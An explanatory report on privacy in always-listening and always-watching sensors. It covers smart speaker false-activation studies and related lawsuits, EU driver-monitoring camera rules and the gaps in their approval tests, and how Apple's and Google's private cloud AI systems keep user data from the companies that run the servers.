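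### Television as test material

To measure false activations, researchers need many hours of speech that they can replay exactly. Two teams used television in studies published in 2020.

Schönherr and colleagues put eleven smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker. They played 24-hour samples of television series, news programmes and speech collections, each sample twice, while light sensors recorded when a smart speaker lit up. They then replayed each suspicious passage ten times to confirm that it could activate the smart speaker. Two reviewers excluded cases where someone had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander". The results for the English wake words cover 312 hours of material.

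| Wake word | False activations | Per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana (Microsoft) | 198 | 63 |
| Alexa (Amazon) | 100 | 32 |
| Computer (Amazon) | 80 | 26 |
| Amazon (Amazon) | 67 | 21 |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 | 14 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | 7 |
| Hey Siri (Apple) | 9 | 3 |

Many of the mistakes involved phrases that sound like the wake word. "Commuter" activated the speaker set to "Computer", and "a city" was mistaken for "Hey Siri". In German, "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), which is common in weather forecasts, was easily confused with "Amazon". Six hours of noise without speech activated nothing, though a car horn in *The Simpsons* did activate Alexa. The team found no noteworthy difference between male and female voices. It recommended two-word wake words, since adding "Hey" takes the user almost no effort.

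The server checks let through about half of the false activations, depending on the wake word. Microsoft's check passed only 8 of 197. At that rate, the household in the example would send about 15 longer clips a year instead of 183, but it would still send 365 short ones.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of twelve Netflix series, more than a million words, to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. Their best-known figure, 0.95 false activations an hour, comes from the worst combination of speaker and series, a second-generation Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. Over all twelve series in the American tests, the speaker running Microsoft's Cortana had the most false activations, 54, or about 40 per 100 hours of material.

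The two studies disagree about Apple's HomePod. It had the fewest false activations of the English-language speakers in the first study, but in the second it had 51, or 38 per 100 hours, more than ten times the earlier rate. Part of the gap may come from the counting methods. Dubois and colleagues counted every passage that lit up a speaker in either round, whereas Schönherr and colleagues dropped those that did not do so again in ten replays. Most false activations are hard to reproduce, and in the Netflix tests the typical one occurred in less than a quarter of the repetitions. The studies also used different programmes, rooms and software versions. A false-activation rate for the HomePod is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester explains how activations were counted.

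How long false activations last matters as much as how often they happen. For every speaker in the Netflix tests, at least half of them ended within about four seconds. But a tenth of the HomePod's lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to capture someone mentioning a diagnosis or a salary.

Television only approximates the speech of a family at home, because actors mostly speak clearly and few households contain hundreds of voices. Dubois and colleagues found more false activations with Spanish dialogue, heavy accents and quiet or garbled speech, so people who speak English with an accent may face a higher risk than the averages suggest. Both studies tested software from 2019 and 2020, so their rates cannot be applied to smart speakers on sale today.

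During the study, between November 2019 and February 2020, the Echo Dots became much less likely to respond to some passages that had activated them before. Dubois and colleagues suspected that Amazon was adapting its detection to what the devices picked up, possibly by building profiles of voices. Reducing mistakes might therefore involve more identification, as it does with fall sensors that learn to tell household members apart.

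### Lights, traffic and logs

Outsiders have three main ways to find out whether a speaker has activated: watching its light, measuring its network traffic or reading the list of recordings in the owner's online account. Dubois and colleagues used and compared all three.

Measuring traffic is the hardest, because the speakers encrypt what they send. The researchers first recorded each speaker for a week in silence, then asked it simple questions at least 135 times. An idle Echo Dot never sent more than 8.9 kilobytes a second to the server that handles speech, while every question produced a peak of at least 15.5. They treated anything above the midpoint, 12.2, as audio. This method worked well for Amazon and Google but failed for the HomePod, whose idle traffic to Apple reached 146 kilobytes a second while a question could peak at only 6.9.

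For the Amazon and Google speakers, camera footage of the lights matched the companies' own logs in at least 96% of cases. Four activations lit up a speaker but never appeared in the log, and for three of them the network traffic suggested that audio had been sent. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had failed to store these recordings or failed to list them. Because there were so few such cases, the researchers did not consider secret recording a significant risk.

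Schönherr and colleagues could read the Echo's traffic and found that it sent microphone audio only when its light was on. They had weaker evidence for the other speakers, where the pattern of traffic suggested the same for all but Xiaomi's. That speaker appeared to upload audio for a second check when a sound nearly matched its wake word, without switching on its light, so a person watching the light would not have noticed these uploads.

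The log is a convenient check for ordinary owners, but Apple did not offer access to its voice recordings, and owners of other speakers rarely looked at theirs. Schönherr and colleagues cite a survey of 116 users in which almost half did not know that the company stored their recordings, and few had deleted one. In another study, two participants used the log to monitor other people in the home.

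### Contractors, children's recordings and the courts

Companies paid people to transcribe and label samples of recordings for training. Training a detector requires examples of speech not meant for it, and accidental recordings are an obvious source. In 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reported that workers who analysed Google Assistant clips had heard personal information and private conversations (Bonifield, 2026, *Google will settle its Assistant spying lawsuit for $68 million*). After this and similar reports about other assistants, many companies paused their programmes.

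The American government's 2023 case against Amazon was about how the company stored and deleted users' data, not about false activations. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion. Even then, it failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases, and FTC guidance on the case says the company could still use the files that remained. The complaint also alleged that Amazon repeatedly failed to fix known problems with the deletion of location data. Amazon said it kept the recordings to respond to commands, let parents review them and improve speech recognition. The FTC answered that the recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults, but that children's privacy law does not allow a company to keep them forever for that purpose.

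Amazon settled, and a court order in July 2023 required it to pay a $25 million civil penalty. According to the Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the order also requires Amazon to delete children's profiles after 18 months without use unless a parent wants to keep them, delete recordings on request, and explain its practices to customers. The FTC's account of the proposed order adds a ban on creating or improving any product with data that a customer has asked Amazon to delete. A perfect wake-word detector would have prevented none of the alleged violations, because these children had meant to talk to Alexa. A researcher monitoring network traffic could not have found a transcript kept in one of Amazon's databases either.

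The lawsuits over Siri and Google Assistant did concern the gate. The plaintiffs in the Siri case, which began in 2019, claimed that Apple had recorded them without a wake word or the press of a button. Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025) reports that they also accused Apple of passing conversations to contractors for review and sharing data with advertisers. Apple admitted no wrongdoing. In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the $95 million settlement final approval in September 2025. iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving* reports that claimants received about $8 per device, for up to five devices. According to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*, Apple also agreed to delete individual users' recordings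 from before October 2019 and to publish a page about "Improve Siri", a programme that users now have to opt into.

Google's $68 million settlement won final approval on 13 October 2026. The plaintiffs alleged that its devices sometimes recorded to improve speech recognition, or in response to sounds such as breaking glass, and that Google sent recordings to outside contractors. According to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026), they also complained that users received advertisements after accidental recordings. Google denies wrongdoing. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers of Google devices can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people who claim for the recordings themselves about $2 to $10. The purchasers had the stronger position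 in court because in 2022 the judge had allowed only their claims to proceed as a class action.

Both companies settled before trial, so no court established how often the assistants had recorded people by mistake. The Siri settlement also covered only people who owned or had bought a device with Siri, so a guest without one had no claim, even if the device recorded a private conversation. Dubois and colleagues had raised the same problem under European law, since a visitor has not accepted a speaker's privacy policy even if its owner has. They thought it unclear whether a device that records without anyone's authorisation complies with the duty of data protection by design.

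### Amazon withdraws an on-device option

In 2021 Amazon gave some Echo owners a setting, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", that let the speaker process commands itself instead of sending the audio to Amazon. The company removed the setting on 28 March 2025. In an e-mail quoted in BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, it explained that Alexa's new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud".

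Amazon also said that fewer than 0.03% of customers used the setting, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. The change therefore affected few people. But the low figure is poor evidence that few people wanted the protection, because the option worked on only three models, in the United States and in English, and customers had to find it and switch it on.

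Amazon moved the remaining users to "Don't save recordings". Under this setting, the company receives the audio but promises not to keep it, so a protection once built into the architecture now depends on policy. Two years earlier, the government had accused Amazon of breaking its promises about deletion. The Conversation (2025) reports that customers who refuse storage also lose personalised features, and Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, reports that Amazon was disabling Alexa's voice ID, which recognises who is speaking.

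The change removed Echo owners' option to have the speaker process commands itself after it detected the wake word. The wake-word detector stayed in place, although some coverage gave the impression that Alexa would now transmit everything people said at home.

Apple, by contrast, has moved wake-word confirmation onto the device. In 2020 its devices still relied on a server for this step, but in the design of the iOS 17 period, recent hardware completes every check locally before accepting a request. Dubois and colleagues had recommended this change to all manufacturers, since a speaker that can reject false activations itself does not need to upload them first. Genuine requests that need more computing power than the device has still go to a server as audio or text, and their privacy depends on the operator's conduct unless the server itself prevents the operator from accessing them.

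## Driver-monitoring cameras under EU vehicle rules

Carmakers in the European Union have less choice than Amazon, which was free to withdraw the Echo's on-device option. Since 7 July 2026, nearly every new car and van has needed a system that warns a distracted driver, which in practice means using a camera aimed at the driver's face. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which imposes this duty, also requires the system to work as a closed loop, in which sensor data serve one function inside one system and do not leave it.

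The duty has covered new vehicle types since 7 July 2024 and all new vehicles since 7 July 2026. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) confirms the second date for cars and vans. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) allows unequipped vehicles from small-series manufacturers to be registered until July 2028, and exempts small-series vehicles with very low driver's seats altogether.

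Carmakers use type approval, a form of conformity assessment, to show that they comply. Before a new model goes on sale, the manufacturer submits a vehicle and a file of documents. A technical service, a testing organisation working for the national approval authority, examines both. Somebody could therefore check the closed loop before sale, an opportunity that did not exist for smart speakers.

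### From an infrared image to a line of sight

Autotouring, a Luxembourg motoring magazine, describes the equipment as an infrared camera that monitors the driver's head and eye movements. Infrared lamps can light a face at night without dazzling anyone. Software typically finds the face and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes, the edges of the eyelids and the tip of the nose. The spacing of these points shows which way the head is facing. The position of the pupil, often measured against the lamp's reflection on the front of the eye, shows how far the eye has rotated. The software combines the two to calculate a line of sight, then extends it until it meets a surface such as the windscreen or the driver's lap.

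Software can also detect drowsiness from the same images by measuring the gap between the eyelids and calculating how much of the time the eyes are closed, known as PERCLOS (percentage of eyelid closure). EU law requires a separate drowsiness warning, but *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) does not require a camera for it. The system must analyse the driving itself. One sign of drowsiness is a drop in small steering corrections together with a rise in large, fast ones. Manufacturers may add physiological measurements as a second source.

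Manufacturers validate the drowsiness warning by testing it on at least ten people, who usually rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes on a nine-point scale. The system has to respond at level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". One way to pass is to detect more than 40% of drowsy episodes on average, or 35% in tests on an open road, so an approved system may miss more than half. The Commission set these thresholds low because it considered the technology immature.

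### The closed loop in three legal texts

Article 6(3) of the 2019 regulation covers both the drowsiness and the distraction warning, and the European Commission then wrote detailed rules for each. The three texts overlap but are not identical. The privacy clauses for distraction are in the Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), which belong to the regulation later numbered 2023/2590.

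| Subject | 2019 regulation, Article 6(3) | 2021 drowsiness rules | 2023 distraction rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording and keeping data | Only what the purpose needs, within a closed loop | Same limit | Same limit |
| Access by third parties | Never | Not repeated | Not repeated |
| Deletion | Immediately after processing | Not repeated | Not repeated |
| Biometric data | Not mentioned | System must work without it, "including facial recognition" | System must not identify anyone, but may use a camera |

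The last row clarifies whether eye-tracking cameras may process images of a driver's face, which the drowsiness rules left open because such images might count as biometric information. The 2023 annex defines biometric data as data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, and it permits the system to use camera data as long as the system itself does not identify the person. This restriction does not make the images anonymous, since anyone who recognised the driver could still identify them from a stored frame.

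The annexes do not define "closed loop", and the 2019 regulation also uses the phrase for event data recorders, which store speed, braking and similar data around the moment of a crash. These recorders must "operate on a closed-loop system", yet national authorities can obtain their data for accident research. A closed-loop requirement therefore does not rule out official access to the data. For driver monitoring, the bans on third-party access and on keeping data after processing give stronger protection, but the detailed rules omit them.

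The software can delete each image immediately after calculating the driver's line of sight, and then needs only a timer to measure how long the driver has been looking down. But the 2023 annex also lets manufacturers adapt the warnings to "previous events" and the driver's behaviour, which requires some record of earlier glances. The annex doesn't limit how long manufacturers may keep that record, so they could erase it when the driver switches off the car or keep it for months, and might describe either as necessary for the system to function.

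### Three and a half seconds

The distraction rules divide the driver's surroundings into three areas, measured from a fixed point that represents the eyes. Area 1 is the roof and the parts of the cabin more than 55 degrees to the left or right. Area 2 is the windscreen and windows, with a margin of 10 degrees around them. Area 3 is everything else more than 30 degrees below eye level, though the manufacturer may extend it. Only a gaze into Area 3 has to trigger a warning.

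On a surface 70 centimetres ahead of the driver, the 30-degree boundary lies about 40 centimetres below the eyes. A 5-degree error in the estimated line of sight would move this boundary up or down by 8 or 9 centimetres, enough to put a glance at the top of a central screen on the wrong side of it.

The time the system is allowed to take depends on speed. It may take up to 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions related to the driver, the vehicle or the surroundings, if the manufacturer has declared those conditions in advance.

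| Speed | Warning after at most | With the extension | Distance covered at the lowest speed in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h and above | 3.5 seconds | 5 seconds | 49 metres, or 69 with the extension |
| 20 km/h to just under 50 km/h | 6 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 33 metres, or 42 with the extension |

Because the limit changes abruptly, a driver at 49 km/h can travel about 82 metres before the car has to react, much further than at 50 km/h. At 130 km/h, a car travels 126 metres in 3.5 seconds.

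The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. Drivers can switch off the warning or the whole system, depending on the model, but whatever they switched off comes back on when they next start the car.

Some common distractions fall outside the test. A phone in a windscreen mount sits in Area 2, so a driver can read messages on it without triggering the required warning. A driver who looks down for three seconds, up for one and down again may also get no warning, because the timer is only required to ignore very brief interruptions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023) limits the first version of the rules to long visual distraction, with requirements on intermittent distraction planned by July 2027.

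In the approval test, called a spot check, a driver looks at points in up to fourteen zones. The zones include both knees, the lap, the passenger's footwell and seat, the glove box, the air vents on either side, the instrument cluster, the gear shifter and the infotainment display. The manufacturer proposes the exact points. The driver looks at each point at 20 to 35 km/h and again at 50 to 65 km/h, on a track or in a simulation. A vehicle with all fourteen zones therefore needs at least 28 measurements.

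Before each measurement, the system must have judged the driver attentive for at least 15 seconds. The driver then looks at the point until a warning comes or until at least 3 seconds after it was due. The system misses a point if it gives no warning within 4 seconds at the higher speed or 6.5 seconds at the lower, including half a second for measurement error. The technical service can repeat a missed point twice, with a different distracted action each time. If the system misses any one point in the original test and both repeats, it fails the whole spot check.

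The repeats make the test more forgiving than the single-failure rule suggests. Suppose a system misses one glance in five, at random. The chance of three misses in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the chance of passing all 28 measurements is

(1 − 0.008)²⁸ ≈ 0.80.

A system that misses a fifth of long downward glances would thus pass four times out of five, while one that misses half of all glances would pass only about 2% of the time. The Commission introduced the repeats because any system's interpretation of human behaviour will sometimes be uncertain. The repeats filter out a test driver's mistakes, but they also hide unreliable detection.

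The rules require manufacturers to minimise false alarms but set no numerical limit, and the spot check counts only missed warnings. A system that beeped needlessly every few minutes could therefore pass, although one that beeped constantly could not, because it would never classify the driver as attentive for long enough to start a measurement. According to n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026), car testers are already annoyed by the beeping, and annoyed drivers are likely to switch the warning off.

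### Where the approval procedure stops

The spot check in Part 2 of the annex tests only gaze detection, so a car that streamed its cabin video to the manufacturer during the check would get the same result as one that deleted every frame.

Part 3 requires the manufacturer to document when the system switches on and off, what it measures, where the three areas lie, how the warnings work and which conditions impair performance. The manufacturer must also supply evidence from repeated tests with human drivers. Part 3 does not require a data-flow diagram, a retention period, a list of other components that can read the camera's data, or proof of deletion.

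The technical service has a general duty to ensure that the system fulfils Part 1 of the annex, which contains the closed-loop clause and the ban on identification. It could use this duty to demand evidence, but the annex sets no method or pass criterion. The 2019 regulation also binds the manufacturer to bans on third-party access and delayed deletion, but Part 1 does not repeat them, so checking them is not explicitly part of the technical service's task.

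Manufacturers may support their main measurements with secondary ones, and the technical service must not give the approval authority the list of secondary measurements. This protects trade secrets, but the authority may approve a system without knowing everything it measures about the driver.

Rhein-Zeitung's *Datenschützer geben Entwarnung bei Kameras im Auto* (2026) reports that German data protection officials see no general breach of the law in the new cabin monitoring. That view is reasonable, because the legal text forbids retention and outside access. However, type approval as it stands is only weak evidence that a particular model complies. Some privacy advocates remain wary of always-on cabin cameras, even those designed not to record, according to The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver*.

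The lack of a privacy test could spread beyond Europe. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) records that in March 2026 countries voted 35 to 0 for a United Nations regulation based on the EU's distraction rules. The EU decision on how to vote (EUR-Lex) describes the new UN regulations as binding on the Union. Adding a privacy test may therefore require agreement at both the EU and the UN.

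### How to inspect a closed loop

A useful inspection would start with how the camera is wired to the rest of the car. In the simplest design, the camera and its processor form one unit that sends out a single signal, "distracted" or "attentive". Testers could record everything on that connection and check that it carries no images. If a central computer runs the monitoring alongside navigation and apps, only software separates the video from the car's modem. Testers would then have to find out which programs can open the camera feed and try to open it from one that should not have access.

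Testers also need to monitor network traffic on every connection the car can use, including its own mobile connection, home Wi-Fi and a phone. They could drive the same route with the camera covered and uncovered and compare the amounts of data sent. An hour of video at a modest 500 kilobits a second comes to 225 megabytes, which would be hard to miss. But two numbers for the driver's line of sight, stored in four bytes each and sent ten times a second, come to only 288 kilobytes an hour and could go unnoticed among ordinary status messages. In a study of Apple's HomePod, idle traffic similarly masked the audio traffic. To rule out small uploads, testers would need the manufacturer's help to read messages before the car encrypts them.

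A car could store camera clips during the day and upload them when parked at home, or save them only after a collision. An inspection should therefore last several days and include parking, hard braking, a simulated crash signal and a connection to workshop diagnostic equipment.

To test deletion, an inspector could hold a card with an unusual pattern in front of the camera, end the drive and search the car's memory for that image. The search should cover permanent storage, error logs and the crash recorder, and the inspector should repeat the test with the power cut mid-drive. Derived data need a separate search, because a car could delete every image and still keep a list of the times the driver looked down. If the searches find nothing, that result applies only to the storage the inspector could read. The inspector would again need the manufacturer's cooperation to read encrypted storage.

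Finally, the inspection has to cover software updates because, as with a smart speaker, an update could undo the protection. Inspectors need to check that the car rejects software from unauthorised sources. They should also repeat the traffic and storage tests on new versions that affect the camera or the modem. The 2023 annex partly helps with this. Where the vehicle's technology allows, periodic roadworthiness tests must be able to verify the system's software integrity through an electronic interface. This could reveal tampering with the approved software, but it would not detect a problem if the approved software itself uploaded video.

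### One driver without glasses or a beard

The spot check needs only one test driver. By default, this person wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. The driver's eyes must normally be within 10 centimetres in front of or behind the fixed reference point and within 5 centimetres above or below it. Manufacturers may admit drivers with glasses, beards or head coverings, or widen the permitted eye position. If the system misses a glance, the technical service may repeat the test with a different driver, so a fault that affects the first driver's eyes but not the second's could be absent from the result.

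There are good technical reasons to test other faces. Glasses can reflect the infrared lamp as a bright spot over the pupil, and some sunglasses block infrared light. Thick frames may hide the eyelids. Software designed for a wide gap between the lids may classify naturally narrow eyes as closed or drowsy. Skin tone should matter less than in ordinary photographs, since melanin absorbs less near-infrared than visible light, but software developed mostly on pale faces could still perform worse on dark ones. Measurement is needed to establish how often these problems occur in a given car.

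Manufacturers should have some of the measurements. Their approval file must state how many people took part in their own tests, who they were and how they were selected. It must also show that the system is effective for "a representative part of the driving population". This requirement is much broader than the spot check, but it applies only within the limits the manufacturer declares. If the system cannot see enough of a driver's face, the manufacturer may disclose this in written information alone, so a driver in sunglasses might receive no warnings and learn why only from the manual. The rules do not require manufacturers to provide separate results for each group or to publish any results, so a buyer with narrow eyes or strong lenses has no official figure to consult.

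The older drowsiness rules include a better test. Instead of reaching the 40% average, which a system can do while failing a few people completely, a manufacturer can show statistically that detection exceeds 20% for 95% of participants. The Commission prefers this option because it favours systems that work equally well for everyone.

One driver is far too few to reveal such failures. If a system does not work at all for one person in ten, a test with one randomly chosen driver has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Testers would need 29 random drivers for a 95% chance of including at least one affected person. They can use fewer if they select the drivers deliberately.

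A simple test might use a panel of drivers with different eye shapes and skin tones, and include clear glasses, sunglasses, beards and headscarves. A small light at each of the fourteen points could tell the driver when to look, so that testers would know exactly when to start timing. Three glances at each point at both speeds would give 84 measurements per person. Testers would publish the misses for each driver and the false alarms per hour of attentive driving. Comparing whole groups reliably requires more people, as in the testing of police face recognition, but a small panel would still expose a system that fails completely for somebody in sunglasses. With each driver's consent, testers could also keep the infrared recordings and use them to test later software versions, if the camera and its position stayed the same.

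A driver-monitoring system can work better for unusual faces without reducing privacy. The rules allow it up to a minute of driving to calibrate, during which it could measure how wide the driver's eyes normally open. If it deletes the result at the end of the journey, it doesn't need to identify anyone. Storing a profile of each family member and matching faces to those profiles would save that minute, but it would identify people, which the 2023 annex forbids.

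### Cameras that keep the footage

Many vehicle cameras are installed to record footage. *Surveillance in vehicles*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, describes inward- and outward-facing systems that film the journey and can save footage automatically after a crash or sudden stop. A haulage company can use a clip of the cabin to see whether the driver was asleep, on the phone or not at fault, and managers can use it in training. If the camera uploads the clip immediately, the company has a copy even if the vehicle burns or somebody removes the memory card.

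A closed loop gives up these benefits. It can warn a driver who looks down, but after a crash it holds no video to show that the driver was watching the road. But an employer who receives cabin video can also see meals, phone calls and passengers, and an employee may find it hard to refuse the camera. A company could reduce the intrusion by keeping a few seconds of video around each serious event and deleting the rest in the vehicle. Drivers would then depend on the company's settings and its definition of a serious event.

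Article 6(3) applies only to the two mandatory warning systems, not to every camera in the cabin. A lorry may therefore have two cameras aimed at the driver's face, with only one subject to the closed-loop requirement. The other is covered by the GDPR and national law, and the European Data Protection Board has not issued a specific rule for it. *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment* (Talus, 2025), a letter from the board's chair to a member of the European Parliament, refers to general guidelines on video devices and to differing national requirements. Organisations that use in-car cameras should assess their own legal role and the risks, inform people and respect their rights.

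The distraction warning may switch itself off while a system that steers and controls speed is active, provided that the assistance system has suitable driver monitoring of its own. This exception matters more as such systems spread. The Next Web reports that the Netherlands has become the first EU country to approve Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving. Article 6(3) does not mention the assistance system's monitoring, so a manufacturer could argue that the bans on retention and third-party access do not cover it, even if it uses the same camera. The GDPR would still apply, but under some conditions it allows retention and sharing that Article 6(3) bans.

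The crash recorder may become another route for driver-monitoring data to leave the closed loop. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* would make recorders store whether the distraction warning was on and how many seconds had passed since the last one, up to 240. Investigators would get no image, but they could learn, for example, that the car had warned the driver three seconds before a collision. This would help them find out whether the warnings prevent crashes. It would also preserve information about where the driver had been looking, and regulators would have to decide whether the car must delete that information immediately.

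## Cloud servers designed to keep sensor data from their operators

A car can analyse its driver's face on board because the task needs little computing power. But some questions about a photo or recording, and some requests that follow a wake word, require AI models too large for a phone, so the data have to leave the device. The operator of an ordinary cloud service could then read them. End-to-end encryption hides a message from the company that carries it, but it cannot solve this problem because, as Apple explains in *Private Cloud Compute*, a model cannot work on a photo that its server is unable to decrypt.

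Apple introduced its system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which it first used to make suggestions on Pixel phones and to summarize transcripts in their Recorder app. Both companies promise that nobody except the user can access the data on these servers, "not even Google", as Yagnik (2025) wrote in *Private AI Compute* at the launch. Since the companies own the machines, such a promise would normally be privacy by policy. Both companies try to enforce it through architecture, so that users have to trust the operator less.

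### From the phone to the server and back

Suppose a tourist photographs a street with several passers-by and asks their phone which building used to be the post office. The phone has to send the photo to a cloud server. Whoever controls the server might read the photo, a risk that enclaves address. The server might also run different software from what the company has described, and remote attestation addresses that risk.

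An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read. On an ordinary server, every program's memory is readable by the operating system and by the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. Google's intermediate servers use AMD processors that encrypt the memory of each virtual machine, and according to SiliconANGLE (2025), neither the hypervisor nor the operating system can decrypt it. An administrator who copied the memory would get scrambled data. The processor must decrypt a photo to work on it, so users still have to trust the chip's designer.

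Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware that lets another machine verify which software is running. As the server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint (a hash) of the software it loads, which would differ if even one character of the software changed. The hardware signs the fingerprint together with the server's public encryption key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. If the signature didn't cover the key, an impostor could forward a genuine server's statement with its own key and decrypt photos meant for the server.

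In Apple's system, the photo takes this route:

1. The phone receives a short list of available servers, which Apple calls nodes, and verifies each one's certificate and attestation.
2. The phone encrypts the photo and the question so that only those nodes can decrypt them.
3. Another company's relay forwards the encrypted request without the phone's network address.
4. One of the nodes decrypts the request, and the model produces an answer.
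5. The node returns the answer and deletes the data belonging to the request.

Apple dedicates the whole node to the task and controls all the software on it, rather than isolating part of a general-purpose server. A separate processor, the Secure Enclave, protects the keys but does not run the model. Each time the node restarts, the Secure Enclave creates new random keys for the disk, so any data that the node failed to delete becomes unreadable.

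*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, gives the most detailed outside account of Google's route. The phone sets up an encrypted connection using a public key built into its software. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it on behalf of a front-end server only if that server has a permit from Borg Prime, the program that coordinates tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the permit after checking the server's attestation. The front-end server forwards the photo to a second server, which assigns it to one of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Another server then filters the answer for copyrighted content and breaches of Google's policies. The servers keep the photo only in working memory and discard it when the session ends.

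An iPhone compares a node's attestation with a public list before it sends anything. At the time of the review, a Pixel phone relied largely on Google's internal services for this comparison.

### Fingerprints in a public log

Attestation identifies the software but does not establish that it behaves well. A company could write a version that copies every photo, approve it and attest to it truthfully. Apple addresses this with a transparency log, a public list of software fingerprints. The company can add entries to the list but cannot remove any without detection. In a simple log of this kind, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry would change all the later ones.

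An iPhone does not send data to a node whose software fingerprint is missing from the public log. If a government ordered Apple to build a special version of that software to spy on one person, Apple would have to list that version in the log, or the person's phone would not send data to nodes running it.

Researchers also need the program itself, because they can use a fingerprint to recognise a program but not to read it. Apple publishes the software within 90 days of the log entry, or when an update replaces it, if sooner. A phone may therefore send photos for weeks to software that no outsider has been able to inspect. The log does not prevent Apple from releasing a version that breaks its privacy promises, but it makes doing so risky because researchers will eventually be able to examine that version.

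### Separating the photo from its sender

If requests arrived with network addresses, attackers who had taken over one server could wait for a particular person's photo. The relay is meant to prevent this by hiding the tourist's address from the server, which can decrypt the photo. The relay's operator sees the address but cannot decrypt the photo. Google uses relays at the internet companies Cloudflare and Fastly.

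The company must still make sure that requests come from genuine devices and limit how many each one sends, and an ordinary login would reveal the user. Both systems solve this with blind signatures. The phone picks a random token *m* and a random number *r*. It then sends *m* · *r*ᵉ to a server that signs tokens, where *e* and *n* form the server's public key. The server signs by raising this number to its secret power *d*:

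(m · rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ · r (mod n)

The phone divides by *r* and keeps *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on a token that the server has never seen.

Real keys have hundreds of digits, but a small example with *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7 shows how this works. Suppose the token is 5 and the random number is 2. The phone computes 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The server raises this to the power *d*, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28. The phone divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. Anyone can verify the signature by cubing 14 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5, the original token. The signing server knows which phone sent the 7, but cannot connect that phone with the 5 and the 14 that later accompany the photo.

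Apple's system also encrypts each request so that only a few nodes can decrypt it. If Apple had 10,000 nodes and a phone chose 50 for each request, one compromised node could decrypt about one request in 200. Apple's load balancer, which proposes the nodes, cannot identify the user and so cannot direct a chosen victim's requests to the compromised node.

None of this hides what is in the picture. If the tourist had photographed their own front door, the photo could reveal the address to the server. The size of the encrypted message also reveals some information, since Google's system did not pad messages to a standard length when NCC Group examined it.

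Attestation runs in both directions, since Google's servers also check the phone's condition and the integrity of its app. Critics object to attestation being used against device owners. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme*, attacks an experimental Google service, separate from Private AI Compute, that would let companies block people who use independent versions of Android. Many of those people chose these versions to protect their privacy.

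### Apple's five requirements

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute around five requirements and matched each with technical measures.

| Requirement | Meaning | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Use the data only to answer the request, and keep nothing | Deletion after the reply, recycled memory, new disk keys at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Rely on technical limits that outside components cannot undermine | Only software that Apple has signed can run; load balancers and relays have no decryption keys |
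| No privileged runtime access | Give administrators no way in, even during an emergency | No remote login or debugging tools; only predefined logs and measurements can leave |
| Non-targetability | Force anyone who wants one person's data to attack the system broadly | Relay, blind signatures, a limited set of nodes per request, hardware inspection |
| Verifiable transparency | Let researchers verify the other promises | Public log, published software, phones that refuse unlisted versions |

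In its account of a talk about the system, the conference organiser AI Engineer gives the removal of remote login as an example of using a technical limit instead of a rule. Some of the protection still depends on people following procedures. Apple takes high-resolution images of each node's components before sealing the machine, and several Apple teams inspect it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Reviewers also decide which measurements may leave a node and could approve one that reveals too much.

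Every quarter, auditors examine how Apple sets up and verifies the nodes and protects the information inside them. According to Apple, the auditor gives no opinion or assurance about the company's AI services, so a clean report is not evidence that the software handles a photo correctly.

### Apple's software in Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* attributes the move to a new generation of models developed with technology from Google's Gemini family. The most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning, run on NVIDIA chips at Google, and Apple's own nodes remain in service.

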